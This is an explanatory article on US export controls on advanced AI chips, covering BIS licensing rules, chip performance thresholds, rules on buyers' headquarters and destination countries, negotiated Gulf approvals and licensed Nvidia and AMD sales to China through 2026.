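# Export controls and chip smuggling: how law limits who can buy AI compute

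## What an export control on AI chips is

An export control is a rule that forbids sellers from sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a government's permission. The United States applies such rules to advanced AI chips, the data-center processors that supply most of the computing power, or compute, for training and running AI models. These rules can stop a buyer from getting compute even if it has the money. When sellers have no stock or a data center has no electricity, a buyer can usually still get compute by paying more or waiting longer. An export control, however, depends on who the buyer is and where it is, and a law-abiding seller cannot waive it for a higher price.

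Export controls come up in debates on AI risk because a buyer excluded by law may get less compute for the same money, or none. Many arguments in these debates concern what a company, a government, or an AI system acting without human control could do once it had gathered enough resources, and people who make them often assume that money buys compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, gives the official reasons in its newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its concern is that foreign armed forces and intelligence services could use advanced models to develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order has changed the term in federal documents.)

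*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for controlling chips rather than the models themselves. Training a large model takes physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it, and they can measure the compute in operations. Compute is also "excludable", meaning that a government can keep a particular party from having it. Algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are files that are easy to copy.

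Excluding a buyer works only if the buyer cannot turn to another seller. Outside China, a handful of American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. Nvidia is by far the largest seller, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers. These companies rely on contract factories, called foundries, to make their chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. A government that can make these few companies follow its rules can therefore set terms for most of the world's supply.

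### The path of one server

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California and sends the design to TSMC, whose factory in Taiwan prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC or a packaging company then mounts the chip beside its memory and tests it. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds eight of these chips into one server, along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A distributor in Singapore buys a few hundred of the servers and sells them to the owner of a data center in Malaysia. The owner rents them to a tenant, which may be anywhere and uses them over the network. Large cloud companies often buy directly from the server maker, so many real supply chains are shorter.

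Near the start of the supply chain, the parties know each other well, because a foundry works with a designer for months before it can make a new chip. BIS takes advantage of this by requiring foundries and packaging companies to carry out checks, which it extended in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a designer without approved or authorized status orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled data-center chip until the evidence overcomes the presumption. Without this presumption, an excluded buyer could design its own chip and have TSMC make it.

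The chip designer and the server maker know less about who uses the chips once a distributor is involved, and less still further along the supply chain. They may have a form with the final customer's name and address, but the distributor arranges delivery, and neither company sees the servers arrive. The data-center owner can then move the servers or resell them. The tenant, who is furthest from the sellers, has a contract with the data-center owner but not with the companies that made or sold the hardware, and may be renting on behalf of somebody else.

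Ansari argues that export controls rely on several abilities they do not themselves provide. Somebody has to verify who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country to a forbidden one, and keep excluded parties from renting the same compute. BIS has made companies do much of this work. Its November 2026 rule requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to examine their customers, including anyone who owns or controls a customer indirectly. These checks depend on asking questions, so their quality varies with what a distributor or tenant chooses to disclose and how hard the seller presses.

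### The legal vocabulary

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology, many of which have both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover data-center chips, for example, while separate State Department rules cover missiles.

Lawyers first ask whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Everything inside the United States is, with some exclusions such as printed books, and so is every US-origin item anywhere in the world. BIS's *Part 734* notes that this alone does not create a duty to get a licence. An office chair made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can send it to most countries without a licence. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For chips,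 the item criterion depends largely on performance thresholds.

The EAR covers three kinds of movement. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an *export*. If its owner in Singapore then ships it to Malaysia, that is a *reexport*. If the new owner sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an *in-country transfer*. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a server that passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai counts as an export to China. The rules also cover technology shared inside the United States. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, a company in Texas makes a "deemed export" when it shows controlled chip technology to a foreign engineer in its own office.

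A change of use is enough to count as an in-country transfer, even if the server stays in its rack. Morrison Foerster notes that under the new rule on data centers, the company holding the chips when their use changes can be required to get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

A *licence* permits a particular transaction, such as the sale of 200 servers to one named company. BIS also publishes *licence exceptions*, which are standing permissions with conditions attached. One supply-chain exception lets companies send controlled chips to private manufacturers and warehouses abroad without a separate licence, provided that the final customers are outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The companies must keep count of the chips that enter and leave each facility, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI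 laws. Most of that January 2025 rule is now void, but BIS kept this exception.

*Country groups* are lists of countries that BIS treats alike. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, which here covers Hong Kong, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside this group. A seller can normally send an advanced AI server to a German company in Munich without a licence, but needs one to send the same server to Shanghai. Since 19 November 2026 sellers have also needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS names these countries individually because it sees a high risk there of diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one.

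The *Entity List* names foreign companies and other parties. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, is on it, so a supplier needs a licence to send Huawei even modest US-made components that other Chinese companies can buy freely. A listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by setting up or buying another company. BIS has written a rule that would extend the restrictions to firms in which listed parties own 50% or more, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027. The gap is smaller for AI chips, because a separate test covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

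Several of the controls apply only if the seller has *"knowledge"* of some fact, such as where the chips will go. In the EAR, the word also covers awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials may infer that awareness when someone has deliberately avoided finding out. For example, a two-month-old company with no data center might order 300 servers for delivery to a freight warehouse. A distributor that chooses not to ask where they are going may "know" the answer in the legal sense, but it may not if it asks and receives convincing forged papers. The standard is therefore less effective against buyers who lie well than against careless sellers.

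### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A Taiwanese company made the chip in the example, and a Singaporean company is buying the server that contains it. The chip has never been in the United States, so nobody has exported it from there in the ordinary sense of the word.

With some exceptions, a foreign product with American parts is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few destinations such as Cuba. This rule works for a foreign machine with American components inside it, but it works badly for a chip from TSMC, because much of the American contribution is in the design software and the factory's machines, neither of which adds a part to the chip that could be priced.

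The foreign direct product rule deals with this by making control depend on how the factory made the product. Its version for AI chips, which AGORA reproduces, has a product test and a destination test.

To meet the product test, an item must be a controlled AI chip or a computer of the controlled kind, and must have one of two links to American technology. The first is that the item is the "direct product" of certain technology or software subject to the EAR. The second is that the item comes from a plant that is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can be enough to establish the second link. TSMC's factories contain many machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA.

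Any location worldwide now meets the destination test. The test also covers chips that will be built into larger equipment, such as servers. BIS wrote this worldwide scope into the January 2025 rule and kept it when rescinding most of the rest, a decision Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

Applied to the example, the rule works like this:

1. The chip meets both tests while it is still in Taiwan, so it is subject to the EAR.
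2. The server maker ships the finished server from Taiwan to Singapore. The item is moving "from one foreign country to another foreign country", in the words of BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, so this is a reexport under US law.
3. Singapore is one of the five countries that BIS has singled out, so the shipment needs a licence. It would not need one on that ground if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States and the seller filed the required reports.
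4. If the distributor then sells the server to a company in Shanghai, that is a second reexport, and the distributor needs a licence for it.

The worldwide scope matters most at the second step. The chip is under US law when it leaves the factory, and it stays under US law each time it changes hands. If the rule covered only chips that a seller knew were going to China, the US would have to prove what the seller knew about the resale to have jurisdiction over the sale to Singapore.

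A distributor in Singapore cannot inspect the machines in a Taiwanese factory, but it can ask its supplier for a written certificate that the product is subject to the EAR. BIS publishes a model certificate. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not accept it as a company's only check. BIS can also tell a company directly that the rule covers a given product. It may do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

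Foreign companies obey mostly because they depend on American goods. BIS can put a company that breaks the rules on the Entity List, or issue an order that cuts it off from items subject to the EAR, and a foundry that lost its American machines, spare parts and software would struggle to keep producing. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

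This dependence on American technology also limits the rule. A factory that used none at any essential step could make AI chips that the rule doesn't cover, and anyone with the money could buy them. Ansari thinks the period when chipmaking is concentrated enough for this general kind of control is already ending.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure compute. Analysts often convert the counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the compute of one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. The research group Epoch AI bases its conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers eight binary digits long, and "dense" means the figure excludes the extra speed a chip can gain by skipping zeros.

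Nvidia's older A100 performs about 624 trillion such operations per second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or roughly 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e. The B200, from the generation after the H100, counts as more than two H100e.

H100-equivalents have no legal force. US rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. H100-equivalents also leave out memory and networking, which can matter as much as raw speed for some work. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processing speed as the H100, even though its memory is larger and faster.

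## How the rules sort chips and buyers

BIS has rewritten its tests for chips and for buyers several times since October 2022, often because companies could comply with the earlier rules and still get most of what those rules were meant to deny them.

### The October 2022 thresholds

On 7 October 2022 BIS published a rule that required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The second was an interconnect speed (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other processors) of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

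The bit length is in the formula because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying each figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,992, so a company cannot change the result by choosing which one to publish.

Interconnect speed matters mostly for training. A developer spreads a large model over thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. Slow links make them spend more time waiting.

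The A100 only just reached the thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 passed both by a wide margin. The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell a chip outside the rule if it fell below either one, and it chose to slow the interconnect. The A800, introduced in late 2022, calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 and is an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

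Chinese companies could buy both chips without a licence. Buyers that ran finished models on a few chips at a time lost very little performance. Those that trained models on large clusters lost more, although engineers can recover part of the loss by changing how the chips share the work.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, sorts chips by two quantities:

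TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Data sheets conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the "applicable" area includes all logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

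Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping, and so 1,979 trillion without it. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP of the H100 = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density of the H100 = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of the same size:

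TPP of the H20 = 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density of the H20 = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

BIS set the thresholds in two bands. A data-center chip is in the upper band if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A data-center chip that meets neither test is in the lower band if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2. The 2023 rule let a seller ship lower-band chips to China without a licence if the seller notified BIS 25 days beforehand and BIS did not object.

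Nvidia's published figures give these results for the chips so far:

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

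The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of about 1,940, well under the 4,800 line. But its die measures about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6 and puts it in the upper band. Without the density threshold, a Chinese company could have roughly matched the processing speed of each H100 by buying eight L4s.

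The H20 falls just below the thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, and 2,400 would have put it in the lower band. A die smaller than 740 square millimetres would also have put it there, because its performance density (TPP divided by die area) would have exceeded 3.2. Nvidia kept the H100's large die and disabled much of the processing circuitry on it. The disabled circuitry still counts towards the die area, so the density stays low.

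Neither formula includes memory. The H20 can read its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and it has the H100's full interconnect. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, which is a fair guide to its value for training. But when a company runs a finished language model, memory speed often limits how fast the model runs, and the H20 matches or beats the H100 on some of that work. In April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia directly to impose a licence requirement on the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed how officials judge licence applications for certain chips.

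The rules are looser for gaming chips. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers falls outside both bands if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at about 5,285, exceeded that limit, and Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,707. A fixed threshold lets designers calculate exactly how much performance to remove, which is probably unavoidable if sellers are to know in advance what they may ship.

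### From countries to headquarters

In 2022 the chip controls applied to China, and BIS added Macau a few months later. The October 2023 rule kept the controls on all of China, as The National Law Review notes, and extended them to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS restricts countries in Group D:1, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan, on national security grounds. It restricts those in Group D:4, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, because of missile technology. Close partners such as Israel were exempt even if they were in one of these groups. For most of the countries added, BIS was more concerned that the chips might be sent on to other countries than about how they would be used locally.

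BIS also named particular buyers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a companion rule put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Since then, foundries have needed a licence to send them chips, even chips made outside the United States.

Under these rules, a Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in Singapore, buy H100s there and install them in a Singaporean data center, because the chips never went to a restricted country. BIS dealt with this in the 2023 rule by adding the headquarters test, which treats a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. The test also applies to headquarters in the other D:5 countries, including Iran and Russia, and in Macau. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in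 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where a locally registered company with a Chinese parent needs a licence.

The test applies only outside the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary that buys chips for a data center in Texas. It also depends on the company at the top of the ownership chain. A Singaporean company with no parent counts as Singaporean even if all its customers are Chinese, so the test does not stop it from buying chips and renting them to those customers.

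### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

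The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- *The top tier* consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy for use at home with few restrictions.
- *The bottom tier* consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- *The middle tier* contained nearly everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states. These countries could buy, but only up to a cap.

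The ordinary cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed about 49,900 of them, about half the 100,000 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put into a single site in Memphis in 2024. Each buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the national cap.

A government could double its country's cap by bringing its technology controls into line with those of the United States. A company in a middle-tier country that met security standards could apply for a status that would eventually allow it about 320,000 H100s in one country. American cloud companies had a separate status that let them build abroad without a licence for each shipment, as long as they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than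 7% in any one middle-tier country.

These caps would have been the most direct limit so far on what money could buy, because they applied to countries with which the United States had no particular dispute. A Polish data-center company with the money for 100,000 H100s could not have bought them within the ordinary cap. Nvidia argued that the caps would damage America's lead in AI by driving customers elsewhere, and the European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU members worse than others.

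In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. Morrison Foerster describes the period that followed as uncertain, because BIS had promised a replacement without settling its contents, and because the abandoned rule had also restated some older requirements.

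### The guidance of May 2026

One of those older requirements was the headquarters test. BIS first put the test in one section of its regulations, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another, according to Hogan Lovells's *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, a seller could argue that the test had lapsed too. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS then issued guidance in response to industry questions on this point.

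BIS addressed this doubt on 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement that caused it. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer is elsewhere, and that this requirement has applied since 17 November 2023.

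Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance was prompted by the question of whether Chinese subsidiaries had used the year of doubt to buy chips, and in particular whether those in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, who blamed BIS's failure to enforce certain controls.

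A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the requirements had been in place since 2023, and lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the document as more a clarification than a new restriction. That seems legally right, but according to Hogan Lovells, the guidance also lets data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence keep using and servicing them until further notice. BIS would have had little reason to allow this if it thought no such sales had happened. A subsidiary that bought in time has therefore kept its compute, at least for now.

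McGuire also raised the concern that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary might have TSMC make chips it had designed. He said the guidance left it unclear whether BIS was enforcing the extra checks it requires of foundries. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by leaving designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. Morrison Foerster notes that the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is.

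China's Commerce Ministry treated the guidance as another abuse. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, told reporters on 4 June that the United States was using national security as a pretext, harming Chinese companies and disrupting the chip supply chain (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

### Negotiated approvals for the Gulf

While the worldwide rule went unenforced, the Trump administration negotiated with some countries individually. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023 because they are in group D:4, and American officials had worried about Chinese connections there even before then. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies before it gave up both under American pressure.

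During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw five gigawatts of power, several times as much as the largest AI sites then running. In return, according to the White House, the Emirates committed to building or financing data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a late Blackwell product much faster than the H100. Both companies had to accept security and reporting conditions.

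Microsoft also needed licences for its own data centers in the Emirates. It disclosed in November 2025 that it had received permission in September to ship chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

Money helped the Gulf buyers get compute indirectly. They could not get a licence by offering Nvidia more per chip, but their governments could offer Washington investment in American data centers and a break with Chinese suppliers. A private company with the same wealth usually could not make such an offer alone.

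### Five more countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and, as Morrison Foerster explains, restored the earlier one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extended that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule came from a higher level of government than most. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release.

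BIS chose the five because of the risk of diversion, and the timing suggests that one case influenced the decision. The rule came days after reports on ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Megaspeed denies allegations that it passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region.

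BIS exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent from the five-country requirement if the seller files reports, so American companies in Malaysia can buy chips more easily than Microsoft could in the Emirates.

Suppose a distributor sells identical servers, each with eight H100s, to three companies that operate data centers in Malaysia. None of the three rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, which would bring the chips under a separate control in the same rule. The H100's TPP of 15,832 puts the chips in the upper band, so the result depends only on the buyer.

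| Buyer in Malaysia | Just before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a US company | No licence in practice | No licence, if the seller files the reports |
| Malaysian company | No licence in practice | Licence, because of the destination |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, because of the parent's headquarters | Licence, because of the destination and the parent's headquarters |

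The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations until 19 November, although BIS had said it would not enforce it. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

The Malaysian company's position changed most. It can pay the same price as its American neighbour, but it now has to wait for BIS to approve the sale, and BIS may refuse. Almost nothing changed for an openly Chinese-owned buyer. The new requirement does more against a Chinese buyer that hides behind a Malaysian company. Such a front company previously had to deceive only the seller, but now BIS can also investigate it before the chips leave. BIS will receive many more applications, and how much the requirement helps will depend on how closely it examines them.

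### Objections from the five countries and from industry

Singapore's government has not rejected the rule, but it says its trade figures give the wrong impression. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, cites 2025 statistics showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, while companies there used only 1% of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because sellers ship them directly to other countries.

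A company can have a billing office in Singapore for ordinary reasons, so the 22% is not in itself evidence of smuggling, but that doesn't show where the chips went. If a Singaporean office orders chips for delivery to a third country, Singapore's customs officers may never see them, and officials in the third country may know little about the buyer. Wong expected some effect on this trade but thought it would be manageable. The government cares more about chips that local companies use, and it has offered to help American officials inspect those companies, as it did when BIS checked Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around them.

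Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked the US government to explain how the licensing would work, and planned to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-center projects once he received them. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance and support for companies.

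Johari added that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centers had re-exported chips unlawfully, and that it could not simply accuse people. This lack of evidence carries limited weight because, as Ang reports, Johari's ministry had said five days earlier it was still checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The condition on American companies differs from the BIS licence requirement, which concerns advanced chips going into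 Malaysia, so Anwar seems to have been describing a wider trade negotiation. He expressed concern about the BIS rule but said that Malaysia also had to consider American investment, including a $15 billion project by Google. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that five days later he told two ministers to meet chip companies and assess the restrictions, because they could affect tens of thousands of jobs.

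Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was more accommodating. She told CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub between the United States and China and would examine companies, especially data centers, more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects.

*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) reports the most detailed commercial objection, from a Thai industry source. The source said Thai data centers would have to spend more on buying chips and checking customers. They would need to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the compute, and whether the customer passes it on. If they had to turn some customers away, part of their equipment might sit idle. Projects that rely on Chinese technology companies as tenants could be delayed or have to change their plans.

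The source also thought the exemption would favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies can install the newest chips in Thailand without waiting for a licence, so a Thai customer that wants certainty may choose them over a local provider. BIS can answer that an American parent company is easier to supervise and punish than a foreign one, and that the reporting condition gives BIS some record of where the chips are. But the Thai companies' complaint still holds, because most of them have presumably diverted no chips and face the delay because of the country they are in.

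Some of the uncertainty may not last. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-center company Digital Realty, told reporters that the rule is still interim. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the list of countries or the terms of the exemption afterwards.

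## Licensed sales to China

To lawfully import an advanced AI chip, a Chinese company needs BIS to license the export and Beijing to let the chip into the country. Until the summer of 2025, the American license was the obstacle. Since then, BIS has licensed far more chips than Beijing has let in.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 thresholds, so at first it could sell the chip in China without a licence. Nvidia's revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong reached $17.1 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025, and the H20 was its main data-center product there.

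In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It had designed the chip for the Chinese market and had few other buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for parts it had committed to buy.

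The government reversed itself three months later. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

The legal basis for the 15% was doubtful from the start. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging for licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has authority to take the money. It also reports that former officials had a broader complaint: they thought the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. The United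 States had previously refused to negotiate with China on those terms.

By the time the United States issued the licences, the Chinese government no longer wanted the chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged flaws that could let someone track an H20 or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such flaws. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, particularly for government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter when the licence requirement began. A 15% share of the $50 million would have been about $7.5 million. Smugglers were still bringing more powerful chips into China.

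### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, a few weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) turned the announcement into a licensing policy on 13 January. BIS had previously applied a "presumption of denial" to such chips, refusing applications unless there was an unusual reason to grant one. It now considers each application on its merits if the seller and buyer meet certain conditions.

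The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Unlike the thresholds that decide whether a chip needs a licence, these limits include memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

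The main conditions are:

- *Supply.* The seller must certify that American customers can get enough of the chip and that orders for China will not take factory capacity away from them.
- *Volume.* The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- *Customer checks.* The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, and these must include screening its own customers.
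- *Testing.* An independent laboratory in the United States must verify the chip's performance and security.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes BIS on the last two of these. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the policy weighs the risk of each transaction, especially who will use the chips and for what, instead of imposing a sweeping ban that would also stop low-risk sales. The policy's weak point is that BIS depends on the Chinese buyer to report its customers accurately, and American officials have little power to check inside China.

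The US government also raised its cut from 15% to 25% and changed how it collects the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship it straight to China. Under the new arrangement, the chips pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The chips have to enter the country anyway for the required testing. A tariff on imports is easier to defend in court than a tax on exports, although the government charges this one only because the chips are going to China.

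### Approvals for nearly 880,000 chips

BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a set of them on 19 November 2026. The records cover Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%.

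BIS had rejected or not yet approved most of the volume that sellers requested, but its approvals were still close to the maximum its policy allowed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated early in the year that the volume cap would allow about 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200.

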